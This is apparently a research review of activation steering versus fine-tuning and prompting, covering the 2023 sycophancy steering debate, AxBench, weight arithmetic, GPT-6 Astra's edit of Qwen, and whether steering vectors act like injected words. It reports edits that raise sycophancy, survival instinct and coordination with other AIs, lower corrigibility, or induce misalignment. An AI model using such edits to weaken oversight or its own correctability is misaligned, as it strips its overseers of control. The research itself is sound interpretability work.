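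Tuning effort matters just as much. Steering involves choosing a layer and a strength, fine-tuning involves choosing a learning rate and a number of passes over the data, and prompting involves trying several wordings. A method will look better if it is the only one tuned properly. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports the best scores over a grid of layers and strengths, and warns that a single setting chosen in advance might do worse.

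The strength of the effect is harder to equalise. Suppose steering raises sycophancy by 30 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 15 points in free text, while fine-tuning raises it by 60 and 20 points. Steering keeps half of its effect and fine-tuning keeps a third, but fine-tuning still has the larger effect in free text. An evaluator can vary the steering coefficient and the amount of training until both methods have the same effect on multiple choice, then compare them in free text. The evaluator can also compare the largest effect each method reaches before fluency falls below a fixed standard.

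### The 2023 experiment

The dispute began in the comments on *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*. Turner was impressed that steering seemed to reduce sycophancy beyond what Meta had achieved by fine-tuning Llama 2. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked how anyone could know that fine-tuning couldn't do the same. He guessed that Meta hadn't tried to train against obvious sycophancy, and that doing so would remove it. On this view, steering is roughly another way of training behaviour and might even resemble one large training step towards the positive answers and away from the negative ones.

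The CAA researchers tested this later in 2023 by fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model on the same multiple-choice questions that had supplied the sycophancy vector. They trained one version to give the letter of the sycophantic answer and another to give the other letter. They froze every layer except layer 15, where they also added the vector, so that both methods acted at the same place. The fine-tuned models gave the answer they were trained to give on more than 95% of held-out multiple-choice questions. The researchers then asked open-ended questions and had Claude 2 judge whether the replies were sycophantic.

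Steering raised sycophancy more than fine-tuning did, but both methods lowered it to about zero. The unmodified model was sycophantic on only about 8% of the open-ended questions, which left too little room for a decrease to show which method lowered it better. That was the comparison that mattered for Greenblatt's question. Turner replied that the prediction had been that the two methods' benefits would add up, not that steering would beat fine-tuning, and offered to repeat the test on a harder dataset.

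### Turner's argument about convergence

Turner also had a theoretical reason to expect steering to add something. Fine-tuning usually minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the answer it trains on. This pushes up that answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.2 when p is 0.8 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. A model that already gives the right letter with near certainty therefore learns almost nothing more from the question.

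A contrast doesn't vanish in this way, because the difference between the two answers' activations is zero only if the activations are identical, however likely the model found each answer. Turner compared this to a person who has learned always to walk towards the donut shop at a particular junction. Rewarding that choice again can't teach them anything, but they are still hungrier near the shop than far from it. Adding that difference could make them want donuts anywhere.

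The argument explains how steering could keep working after fine-tuning has converged. It doesn't explain why the remaining difference should be sycophancy, since a confound could remain just as easily. Fine-tuning also needn't use a loss that fades so quickly, and a researcher can stop training early.

Another commenter thought that much of the advantage might come from how the methods weight the examples. CAA counts every pair equally, while the push from fine-tuning depends on how likely the model already found the answer. The commenter suggested reweighting the fine-tuning examples as if the model had found them all equally likely at first. If it gave one answer a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the second would count four times as much. The commenter wasn't confident about this, and equalising the pushes would require giving the likely answer four times the weight, because the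 unlikely answer already gets a push of 0.8 and the likely one only 0.2. Reweighting is still a good experiment because it would change only how fine-tuning weights the examples.

### Greenblatt's replies and the later version

After seeing the results, Greenblatt objected that teaching a model to output a letter is an unnatural way to make it less sycophantic. Anyone who actually wanted this would train on full replies, perhaps with DPO, and would expect better results. (The steering vector came from the same letters, so the test was odd for both methods, but fine-tuning may suffer more from an odd target.)

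Greenblatt also didn't think moving from multiple choice to free text was the generalisation that matters. People can recognise obvious sycophancy and train against it directly. It is harder when the supervisor makes mistakes, for example by rewarding a persuasive but wrong proof, and the model has to generalise correctly despite them. None of the 2023 experiments tested this.

Greenblatt did concede that Liu and colleagues' results, including those with unmatched pairs, suggested that activation methods sometimes need fewer examples than LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. This was on the condition that poorly chosen learning rates hadn't caused the difference.

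Panickssery and colleagues changed the experiment in a later version of their paper. They fine-tuned the whole 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over the data, covered all seven behaviours, and had GPT-4 rate the free-text answers. Higher ratings mean more of the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Unmodified | Vector added | Fine-tuned towards it | Vector subtracted | Fine-tuned against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
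| Coordination with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 2.60 | 3.96 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 4.28 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.60 | 4.34 |

Fine-tuning raised five of the seven behaviours more than steering did, and lowered four of the seven more. Steering both raised and lowered sycophancy and the preference for immediate rewards more than fine-tuning did. It also reduced hallucination, whereas fine-tuning against hallucination increased it.

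The original result for sycophancy held up, but sycophancy was an unusually favourable choice for steering. Training the model to pick sycophantic letters made its free-text answers less sycophantic, which is a clear failure to generalise. It's hard to say how much the other rows favour fine-tuning, because every vector had a coefficient of 1, which nobody matched to the amount of training. Panickssery and colleagues also didn't optimise the fine-tuning settings, which they acknowledge could improve its results.

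In the later version, steering added to the effect of fine-tuning for some behaviours but not others. It pushed the fine-tuned models further in both directions for corrigibility, hallucination and immediate rewards, for example raising corrigibility from 6.49 to 7.28. But adding the refusal vector to a model fine-tuned towards refusing lowered its rating from 5.34 to 4.42. Steering had increased sycophancy on top of fine-tuning in 2023, but in the later version, adding the vector to the model fine-tuned towards sycophancy left its rating at 0.00.

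The methods differ little in compute at this scale. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs, and making a steering vector took less than five minutes on one.

### Prompts as the rival

The 2023 work also compared steering with few-shot prompting, or putting worked examples in the prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter model, sycophantic examples had almost no effect, while the vector had a strong one. A commenter pointed out that in the 13-billion-parameter model, the sycophantic examples seemed to raise sycophancy more than the vector did. Non-sycophantic examples also seemed to raise it slightly, so the commenter suspected a problem with the prompts.

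The criticism was fair, because an honest answer to an ordinary question doesn't stand out as an example of avoiding flattery, so the model may not have inferred what the examples were meant to show. Asking it not to be sycophantic would have been a better test. The experimenter agreed that the prompts should have been chosen more carefully. They had also used the system prompt to ask the model to be honest in every condition, which may have affected the comparison.

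The later version used system prompts that described the behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the vector alone raised the probability of the intended answer more than the prompt alone for four of the seven behaviours. The gap was largest for hallucination, where the score was 0.78 with the vector and 0.52 with the prompt. The prompt did better on refusal, sycophancy and immediate rewards (0.81 against 0.66 for the last). Using both did better than the prompt alone for five behaviours, but slightly worse for refusal and sycophancy.

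Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found better prompts with more effort. They take this as a sign that steering is more reliable, since it doesn't need manual prompt writing. That seems a little generous to steering, because they had searched every layer for the best place to add the vector.

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared the methods on a much larger scale, using hundreds of concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. An AI judge gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean. A reply rated 2, 1 and 1 gets 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a reply with any rating of 0 gets 0, so a method can't score well by filling the text with gibberish about the concept.

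On AxBench, prompting did best and fine-tuning came next. Mean differences were far behind both, although they were among the best methods for *detecting* a concept in text. A steering vector trained by gradient descent did much better than the mean difference. These results largely support the critics of the 2023 prompts. However, AxBench mostly tests whether models can bring a concept into their writing, which is easy to request in words. Prompting may have less of an advantage for a behaviour like sycophancy, because a model can agree to an instruction not to flatter the user and then do so anyway.

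A follow-up paper, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu et al., 2025), trained steering vectors with a preference objective similar to DPO's, which substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. When the task was to suppress a concept, the trained interventions also kept working under adversarial prompts that defeated a written instruction. Prompting therefore still works better for ordinary requests, but steering can have an advantage when the user is trying to override the instruction.

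### Forms and estimators

The trained vectors in AxBench beat mean differences even though both methods add a vector to the residual stream. Hewitt's *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (2026) separates the form of an edit from its estimator. The form is the kind of edit, such as adding a vector or changing some weights, and the estimator is the procedure that finds the particular vector or weights.

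The two methods in the 2023 experiment differed both in what they changed and in how they found the change. CAA added a fixed vector found by subtracting activations, while fine-tuning changed a layer's weights by gradient descent. If steering generalised better for sycophancy, either difference could be the reason. Turner had noticed part of this problem, remarking that fine-tuning could reproduce the vector by changing a bias (a constant that a layer adds to its output) and asking what change fine-tuning would make in practice.

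A toy model shows how two estimators can give different results for the same form. In this model, the first coordinate of an activation represents wanting to please the user, and the second represents picking the option that matches the user's stated view. The score for the sycophantic answer depends only on the second coordinate in multiple-choice questions and only on the first in free text. Reading sycophantic answers changes both coordinates, with a mean difference of (3, 1).

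Gradient descent on the multiple-choice score would find (0, 1), because only the second coordinate improves that score. Scaled to length 1, the mean difference is about (0.95, 0.32). The trained vector raises the multiple-choice score by 1 and the free-text score by 0. The mean difference raises them by 0.32 and 0.95, so it does worse on the training format but generalises much better. The mean difference helps when the other things that change with the answer are also part of the behaviour. If the first coordinate represented chattiness instead, adding the mean difference would mostly make the model talk more.

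Someone can also use a contrast to edit weights. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, both on narrow data. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's and add a multiple of the difference to the original model:

new weights = original weights + k·(weights trained for the behaviour − weights trained against it)

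Anything that both copies learn, such as the format of the answers, cancels, but confounds remain, just as they do with contrast pairs.

| Method | Form of the edit | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | Fixed vector | Difference between activations |
| Trained steering vector | Fixed vector | Gradient descent |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights | Gradient descent |
| Weight arithmetic | Weights | Difference between two fine-tuned models |

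Fierro and Roger used weight arithmetic to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment. The wider generalisation they report makes it hard to argue that editing activations is what protects against overfitting. It also addresses part of Greenblatt's complaint about the 2023 comparison, since Greenblatt had expected some more principled training method to capture the benefits of activation steering. But weight arithmetic differs from CAA in both form and estimator, so we can't tell from its advantage which matters more.

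### When an activation shift equals a weight update

The two forms are also closer than they look. Part of a layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix of weights W. Changing the weights by ΔW gives

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔW·h

and adding a vector s to the activation gives

W(h + s) = Wh + W·s

Adding s to an activation h before multiplying it by the weights W gives the same result as changing the weights by ΔW if ΔW·h = W·s. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to the whole feed-forward step of a modern language model. For small changes, shifting the activation before the step has the same kind of effect as changing the weights inside it, except for one term that comes from changing the step's final matrix. Shifting the activation after the step can supply that term.

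However, the required shift depends on h. If a coordinate is 10 on one prompt and −4 on another, increasing its weight by 0.2 adds 2 to the output in the first case and subtracts 0.8 in the second. A fixed vector can't do both. Adila and colleagues allow for this by training small adapters that compute a different shift for each activation. The adapters have only 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the full model, but their average accuracy is within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives a range of 0.4% to 1.5%. Both ranges are for adapters trained with the fine-tuning objective, so they don't imply that a mean difference would do as well.

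The forms are also not fully interchangeable. A layer adds its output to its input, so in one dimension it might compute x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. This turns 2 into 4 and leaves −2 unchanged. A task might instead require turning 2 into 4 and −2 into −4.

Fine-tuning that only rescales F(x) can't produce 4 and −4, because F(−2) is 0 and the second output stays at −2. An adapter that doubles the layer's whole output gives −4 for the second input but 8 for the first. A fixed vector also fails, because it moves both outputs by the same amount. Combining fine-tuning with the adapter works, because fine-tuning can remove F(x), leaving 2 and −2, and the adapter can then double both. Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of edit together beat either alone by up to 3.8%, but the combination brought little improvement unless they kept the two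 from learning the same directions. This gives some support to Turner's expectation that steering and fine-tuning can add to each other, though for a much more flexible kind of steering than CAA.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen

In November 2026, a widely read experiment by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, seemed to introduce a new way of changing a model. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without using gradients. Astra edited 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Qwen had been getting stuck repeating the same few lines until it reached its output limit, and the edit stopped many of these loops.

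Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, worked through the algebra of the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, with productive reasoning on one side and a looping version of it on the other. Taking the mean difference gave it a direction u for looping. Astra then looked at the weights through which two layers write to the residual stream. The output of each layer is a weighted sum of fixed columns of numbers, and Astra changed some of the columns w as follows:

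new w = w − α·(the component of w along u)·u

At α = 1, the column no longer writes anything along the looping direction. Astra chose α = 6, which turns a component of 3 into 3 − 18 = −15, so a column that encouraged looping now discourages it five times as strongly. In Astra's own trials on maths problems, the unedited model got about 9% right. Removing the direction from every column raised this to 33%, and the stronger edit of 64 columns per layer raised it to 55%. Editing along a random direction gave 12.5%, so the choice of direction mattered.

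The edited columns all change by multiples of u, so at each token the edit only adds some amount of u to the residual stream, depending on how active those columns are. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, therefore describe it as activation steering whose strength depends on the context. They improved the edit by training the part that sets the strength while keeping the direction fixed. Barry reports that a steering vector has the same effect.

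This reading of the Qwen edit is convincing. The edit changes weights, as fine-tuning does, but computes the change by contrasting activations, as CAA does. The table above doesn't include this combination. Astra acted on both activations and weights with a single edit, so it is hard to maintain that this distinction makes steering different in kind from fine-tuning. That leaves Turner's claim that contrasting activations extracts different information from the data than gradient descent does. Which of them generalises better has to be tested for each behaviour.

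In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) tackled the looping problem with fine-tuning instead of steering, training between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers to maths problems. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, this raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, and 50 training examples were enough. In each of the first three layers, training concentrated the changes on a coordinate that hardly varies from token to token. If such a coordinate is always about 10, increasing its weight by 0.2 always adds about 2, so the weight change in effect adds a fixed vector, as steering does. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those coordinates.

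Syed also ran both edits under the same conditions. With up to 32,768 tokens per answer, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the strongest gradient edits scored about 46%. With limits of up to 16,000 tokens, the gradient edits scored higher, with 39.5% against 6.7% at 4,000. Astra's edit combined with a half-strength gradient edit scored 62.2% at the longest limit, using half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. This is good evidence that the two estimators found different things. The comparison doesn't establish which estimator makes better use of its examples, because Astra's edit came from four pairs of handwritten texts and Syed's came from the model's own solutions. Wang and colleagues found that short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real attempts.

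## Testing whether a steering vector is more than an injected word

If a steering vector acts like an extra word in the prompt, adding a wedding vector should have much the same effect as typing "wedding". Turner's team tested this explanation in 2023 with two experiments on GPT-2-XL. Both give evidence against the simplest form of the idea, though the evidence is weaker than the team thought. Work from 2026 has filled some of the gaps in it.

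### Word embeddings and mid-layer activations

A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. Its activation at a later layer is that embedding plus everything the layers have added since, which depends on the surrounding text. If we count GPT-2-XL's layers from 0, a vector recorded before layer 20 has two parts:

vector before layer 20 = difference between the embeddings + difference between the outputs of layers 0 to 19

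(GPT-2 also adds numbers for each token's position, but these cancel when the two texts line up.)

The argument for editing activations depends on the second part. By layer 20, the model has combined neighbouring words and computed much of their combined meaning. A vector recorded there can contain the results, so adding it might give the model an interpretation of a text and not just the words. Adding vectors also allows edits that no text can make. For example, the team pointed out that nobody can type three times "wedding" minus three times a space on top of the word "I".

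Typing a word is a special case of adding a vector. If a position holds only zeros before layer 0, adding the word's embedding there with a coefficient of 1 has exactly the same effect as typing the word. Any difference between steering and typing must therefore come from the vector's contents, location or strength.

### Moving vectors between layers

In their first experiment, the team tried to separate the two parts of the vector. They recorded the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" at three depths, added each version before layer 20, and read the model's completions of "I think you're a".

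| Vector recorded before | Length | Completions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | As recorded | Abusive |
| Layer 0 (embeddings only) | As recorded | No angrier than usual, as far as the team could see |
| Layer 2 | As recorded | Noticeably angrier, but veering between insults and "you're a nice person" |
| Layer 2 | Enlarged about 2.9 times to match the layer-20 vector | Angrier again, but apparently still less so than with the layer-20 vector |

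If the embeddings had caused the anger, the layer-0 vector should have worked about as well as the layer-20 vector. The gain from layer 0 to layer 2 suggests that the first two layers contribute a lot. If layers 2 to 19 only made the vector longer, enlarging the layer-2 vector should have made it work as well as the layer-20 vector. It still fell short, so those layers also seem to add something useful. The team concluded that steering isn't equivalent to injecting extra tokens.

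But the embedding version may have failed partly because its vector was short. Activations in GPT-2-XL grow sharply between layers 0 and 2, so the embedding difference was small compared with the activations at layer 20, and the team describes enlarging only the layer-2 vector.

The other handicap is that GPT-2 doesn't have a single token for "Anger". It splits the word into "Ang" and "er", and "Calm" into "Cal" and "m", so the embedding version added "Ang" minus "Cal" at one position and "er" minus "m" at the next. Neither difference has much to do with anger. The first layers have to combine the pieces into a representation of the word. This could explain much of the improvement at layer 2, in which case the layer-2 vector might be little more than the word "anger". Single-token words would have made a cleaner test.

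The comparison also depended heavily on one word of the prompt. The team noted that with "I think you're" instead of "I think you're a", neither the layer-0 nor the layer-2 version would have had much effect, while the layer-20 version worked with both. This supports the view that the later layers' work matters, but the evidence is a small number of completions from one 2019 model, read by people who apparently knew which vector had produced them.

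A more basic problem with the design is that an embedding added before layer 20 skips layers 0 to 19, which a typed word passes through. The model probably processes embeddings in its early layers, so the embedding may have failed because it was added too late. Turner and colleagues found that a wedding vector made the model talk about weddings even when they added it at the first layer, where activations are still embeddings. The effect grew as they added the vector at later layers, up to layer 6, and then declined. So a word embedding can steer a topic if the early layers process it.

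### Typing the word instead

The second experiment avoids this problem by putting the word in the prompt. The team had GPT-4 write summaries of trends in the wedding and shipping industries, and split them into sentences. They then compared two ways of nudging GPT-2-XL towards weddings. One was to add, before layer 16, the vector for " weddings" minus the vector for a space. The other was to put "weddings" in front of each sentence.

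They measured how well the model predicted the sentences, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the text before it)

A model that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions give lower values. The team divided the perplexity after each change by the unmodified model's perplexity, so a ratio below 1 means the change made the text easier to predict.

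On wedding text, the ratio was 0.875 with the vector and 0.890 with the typed word. On unrelated text, it was 0.994 with the vector and 1.132 with the word. These small differences add up over a sentence. A ratio of 0.875 makes a 20-token sentence about 14 times as probable, and a ratio of 0.890 makes it about 10 times as probable. A ratio of 1.132 makes it about a twelfth as probable, while a ratio of 0.994 hardly changes its probability.

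The vector and the word helped about equally with wedding text, but only the word hurt performance on other text. This is good evidence that the two interventions differ, but weaker evidence that the vector does anything deeper, because a stray word at the start of a sentence is odd in itself. People don't write "Weddings Title: Recent Trends", and "cupboards Title: Recent Trends" might have done just as much damage. Without an unrelated word for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 1.132 has to do with weddings. The team also chose the vector's layer and strength, whereas a typed word has neither setting.

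When the team added the wedding vector before layer 9 or earlier, it also made shipping text noticeably harder to predict, much as the typed word did. Between layers 10 and 17, it made wedding text easier to predict without affecting shipping text. The vector therefore seems to have word-like side effects when added at early layers but not at middle ones. Some of this could be a difference in strength, since the anger vectors the team measured became shorter relative to the prompt's activations in later layers.

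The team admitted that nobody who wanted text about weddings would just type "weddings" in front of the prompt. A more sensible prompt would be "In the following text, talk about weddings a lot". The experiment tested whether steering is the same as adding a word, so it provides little evidence about whether steering works better than an explicit instruction.

### Where steering did look like an injected word

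Several results in the same post support the explanation the team was arguing against. In one demonstration, they subtracted "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly" and added the difference before layer 20. The steered model wrote "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode" and "I'm going to talk about weddings a lot in this book". These outputs reproduced part of the source text's wording, although the vector was supposed to contain something more abstract, and the team found this mysterious.

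The odd predictions after "said" also fit this explanation. With a wedding vector added at that position, the model predicted the next word as if "said" had been replaced by "wedding".

This is less surprising given the size of the vectors. At a coefficient of 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. Each layer rescales an activation to a standard length before using it. The team therefore estimated that about ten elevenths of what the later layers received came from the vector, so steering at that strength comes close to replacing a token.

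The vector "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" was meant to make the model write French, but the steered model kept writing English and wrote that "The 'appelle' is a mare". Another vector, made from a text that said to follow the word "goose" with "aaaahhhh", was meant to give the model that rule. The model produced some moaning and "heeee-oh" but didn't follow the rule. In both cases, fragments of the source text came through without the intended behaviour, as you would expect if the vector mostly carried words.

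But these failures may only show the limits of using single pairs in a weak model. In two newer models, Luo and colleagues later built a French vector that passed their strict comparison with other directions.

### Computed content and changed computation

Even if the transplant test had been flawless, it would have shown only that a steering vector contains something that earlier layers computed, not that adding the vector changes how later layers compute.

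A toy model shows how a vector can pass the transplant test without changing how the model computes. Activations have two coordinates, one for the word "anger" and one for insults, and the score for an insulting reply equals the second coordinate. Layer 1 doubles the first coordinate and adds the result to the second. Layer 2 ignores both. The embedding of "anger" is (1, 0), which layer 1 turns into (1, 2). Adding the embedding before layer 2 leaves the score unchanged, while adding the later vector raises it by 2. The later vector passes the test because layer 1 had already added the insult component when the researcher recorded the vector. Layer 2 does the same computation as before, and the steered model only carries that component to the output.

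Showing that a steering vector is equivalent to a typed word would make steering less novel, but it wouldn't show that its effects are superficial. Typed words often change the later computation a great deal. For example, adding "not" to a question can reverse the answer.

### Word representations in newer models

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) ran the best modern repeat of the embedding comparison in *AutoLexSteer*. They built vectors that push a model from one noun towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Each vector came from lists of clues that never name the word. A list for "bank" might be money, finance, teller and account, and one for "treasury" might be money, finance, bonds and reserve. They added the mean difference between the two sets of lists at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B.

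For comparison, they subtracted the embeddings of the two nouns, scaled the difference to the same length, and added it at the same layer. This removes the length problem of the 2023 test. GPT-4o scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for how clearly they shifted to the target word, and agreed well with human raters on a sample of 200. The averages for 15 target words were:

| What the start of the sentence suggests | Score, clue vector | Score, embedding vector | Rise in perplexity, clue vector | Rise in perplexity, embedding vector |
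|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target word | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| The word to steer away from | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.71 |
| An unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.42 |

The middle row matters most. In the top row, the researchers chose sentences that the unsteered model already tended to finish with the target word, so a high score there is less impressive. The clue vectors scored about three times as high as the embeddings in both rows and did far less damage. Matching the vectors on KL divergence instead of length would probably have widened the gap, because the embedding vectors were more disruptive and would have had to be weakened.

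One example shows that the embedding vector can produce the intended word in the wrong sense. The unsteered model continued "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury for safekeeping". With the clue vector, it wrote "bank for safekeeping". With the embedding vector, it wrote "bank of the river, away from the rising flood".

This result supports the 2023 conclusion that a mid-layer vector contains more than the embedding. But it has the same weakness as the original test, because Wang and colleagues also added the embeddings in the middle of the model. They tuned the layer and strength separately for the embedding vectors but found no setting that worked well, so the layer is less likely to explain the whole difference.

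Wang and colleagues then used the same method to steer behaviour. They made one vector from clues for "refusal" as opposed to "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", and another from clues for "honest" as opposed to "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". On harmful requests, the refusal score rose from 0.46 to 1.66 with the clue vector and to 1.36 with a CAA vector. On misleading claims by users, the honesty score rose from 0.39 to 1.54 with the clue vector and to 1.24 with CAA. The clue vectors also caused less inappropriate refusal and disagreement. The results come from one model, and Wang and colleagues call them preliminary.

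Still, the clue lists contain no examples of a model refusing or being honest. If lists of associated words can produce a better refusal vector than questions about refusing, the vector may contain something close to the meaning of the word "refusal". Steering does not inject a word's embedding, but it looks much more plausible that it injects a concept that has a name.

A word is also represented in the output weights, which the model uses to score it as the next token. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering just adds this representation. They steered models from one software tool to another, for example from a calendar to a notes tool, and compared the steering vector with a direction built from the output weights for the tools' names. The steering vector switched more calls in the middle layers of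 three models, but the output direction switched at least as many at the last layer. They also removed everything the steering vector shared with the output weights of all fifteen tools. The vector kept 92% to 100% of its switches at the middle layers where its advantage was largest, but made at most 2 switches in 210 attempts at the last layer.

So a mid-layer vector can work without containing the output form of the word either. It could still hold the tool's name in another form that later layers translate.

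*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looked for such a form in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token and layer, the researchers found the direction that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. They then split each of the vectors for various concepts into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance.

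They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping one concept for another along the word part put the new item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping along the remainder at equal strength. Most of a concept vector may therefore have little effect on what the model reports.

But a word-like edit can still change a model's reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. After the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appeared in the text. With a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. With the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Perhaps an injected idea of French isn't enough to make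 a model write French. That would help to explain the failure in 2023, though the models and methods are very different.

### When a steered token can replace a prompt token

Steering and prompting can be exactly equivalent in the narrow sense that they produce the same output from an attention head. An attention head takes a weighted average of earlier tokens' values. Suppose the last token of a question has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and a prompt token added after it has a weight of 3 and a value of 6. Together they contribute 1·2 + 3·6 = 20 to the weighted sum, with a total weight of 4. If steering instead gives the question's last token a weight of 4 and a value of 5, without the added token, it also contributes 20 with a weight of 4, so the head's output is the same.

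Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, proved that a suitable vector exists if some change to the activation alters its weight but not its value. The vectors they constructed this way were highly correlated with ordinary mean differences, which suggests that some steering vectors act roughly like an added token.

The proof covers one head in one layer, with everything else held fixed, and the vector depends on the query position. The match is also harder to maintain for longer prompts. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a whole steered model behaves like a prompted one.

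In practice, prompts and ordinary steering vectors change a model's activations differently. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran models on the same response with and without a steering prompt before it, and subtracted the activations. A prompt asking for sycophancy changed some tokens' activations strongly and barely changed others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount to every token's activations. This uniformity seems to be a disadvantage, because when Heyman and Vandeputte trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's uneven pattern, it outperformed existing steering methods.

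### Running the test today

An evaluator repeating the 2023 experiments should begin with single-token words and add their embeddings at both the first layer and the steering layer. The prompts should include an unrelated word as a control, to show how much any stray word degrades the output. To compare side effects fairly, the evaluator can set the vector's coefficient so that the vector and the prompt produce the same KL divergence on neutral text. Raters should score the completions without knowing which method produced them.

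The strongest alternative to a steering vector is a proper instruction in the prompt. *AxBench* puts one before the user's request, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) does the same. In its example, the model is told to include references to programming "even if they don't directly relate to the question", and the question is how to make a cake.

Whether steering or prompting works better can depend on the behaviour tested. Zhu and Zhu compared steering with written prompts on five tasks in four models. Prompts worked well for controlling sentiment and politeness and for getting models to put the final answer to a maths problem in a box. Steering worked better for making models refuse harmful requests and for getting them to write the final answer as plain text. Models may already tend to box such answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to counteract that tendency. An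 evaluator who tests only behaviours that models already tend towards will probably find that prompts work better.

*AutoLexSteer* comes closest to this design, but it uses the embedding comparison only for nouns. For refusal and honesty, it compares the clue vectors with CAA and the unsteered model, so we don't know how they would compare with the embedding of "honest" or a sentence asking for honesty. Sycophancy would be a good behaviour to add, with a clear request to correct the user when they are wrong as the comparison. Beating the bare word "sycophancy" would mean little because it is a poor prompt.

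## Tracing what the added vector does in later layers

The residual stream carries a steering vector to the output even if no later layer responds to it. A sycophancy vector could therefore make "agree" more likely without changing what the later layers compute. Comparing the vector with a typed word doesn't show whether this is happening. To measure how much of the vector's influence reaches the output directly, an evaluator has to hold the later layers' outputs at the values they would have without the vector.

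### Splitting the effect in two

The evaluator runs the model without steering and stores the output of every later layer at every token. They then add the vector and run the model again on the same text, replacing each later layer's output with the stored one. The final activation is the unsteered one plus c·v, so any change in the answer is the vector's direct effect.

Suppose steering normally raises the logit difference by 2.0, but by only 1.4 when the later layers are frozen. The direct effect is then 1.4/2.0 = 70% of the total, and the mediated effect is the remaining 0.6, or 30%. The direct share can also exceed 100%. If the increase with frozen layers were 2.6, the direct share would be 130% and the mediated effect would be −0.6, meaning that the later layers normally cancel part of the direct effect.

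The added vector directly affects the next word only at the token from which the model predicts that word. Vectors added at earlier tokens can reach this position only through attention, so their effect is entirely indirect.

Normalisation complicates the split. Before scoring words, the model rescales the final activation to a standard length. Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 0), the standard length is 1, and the first two numbers after rescaling are the scores of two words. The activation has length 5, so the scores are 0.6 and 0.8. Adding (0, 0, 12) leaves the first two numbers unchanged before rescaling but increases the length to 13, so the scores fall to 0.23 and 0.31 and the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08.

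Because of the rescaling, the two parts also may not add up to the total. The evaluator can measure the mediated effect separately by letting the later layers respond and subtracting c·v just before the final rescaling. In the example above, this might give 0.9 instead of 0.6. It is best to report both.

### How many layers are left

*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* added the first sycophancy vector at layers 28 to 30 of a 32-layer model. Very little computation remained for the vector to change, so a large direct effect on the output would be unsurprising. The follow-up on the chat model, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, used layers 21 to 28. A small test at layers 10 to 20 found no significant effect at most of them, though layer 15 was the clearest exception.

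Later studies usually add the vector nearer the middle of the network. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, adds it at layer 40 so that half the network can still act on it. Adding the vector there doesn't show that the later layers do act on it.

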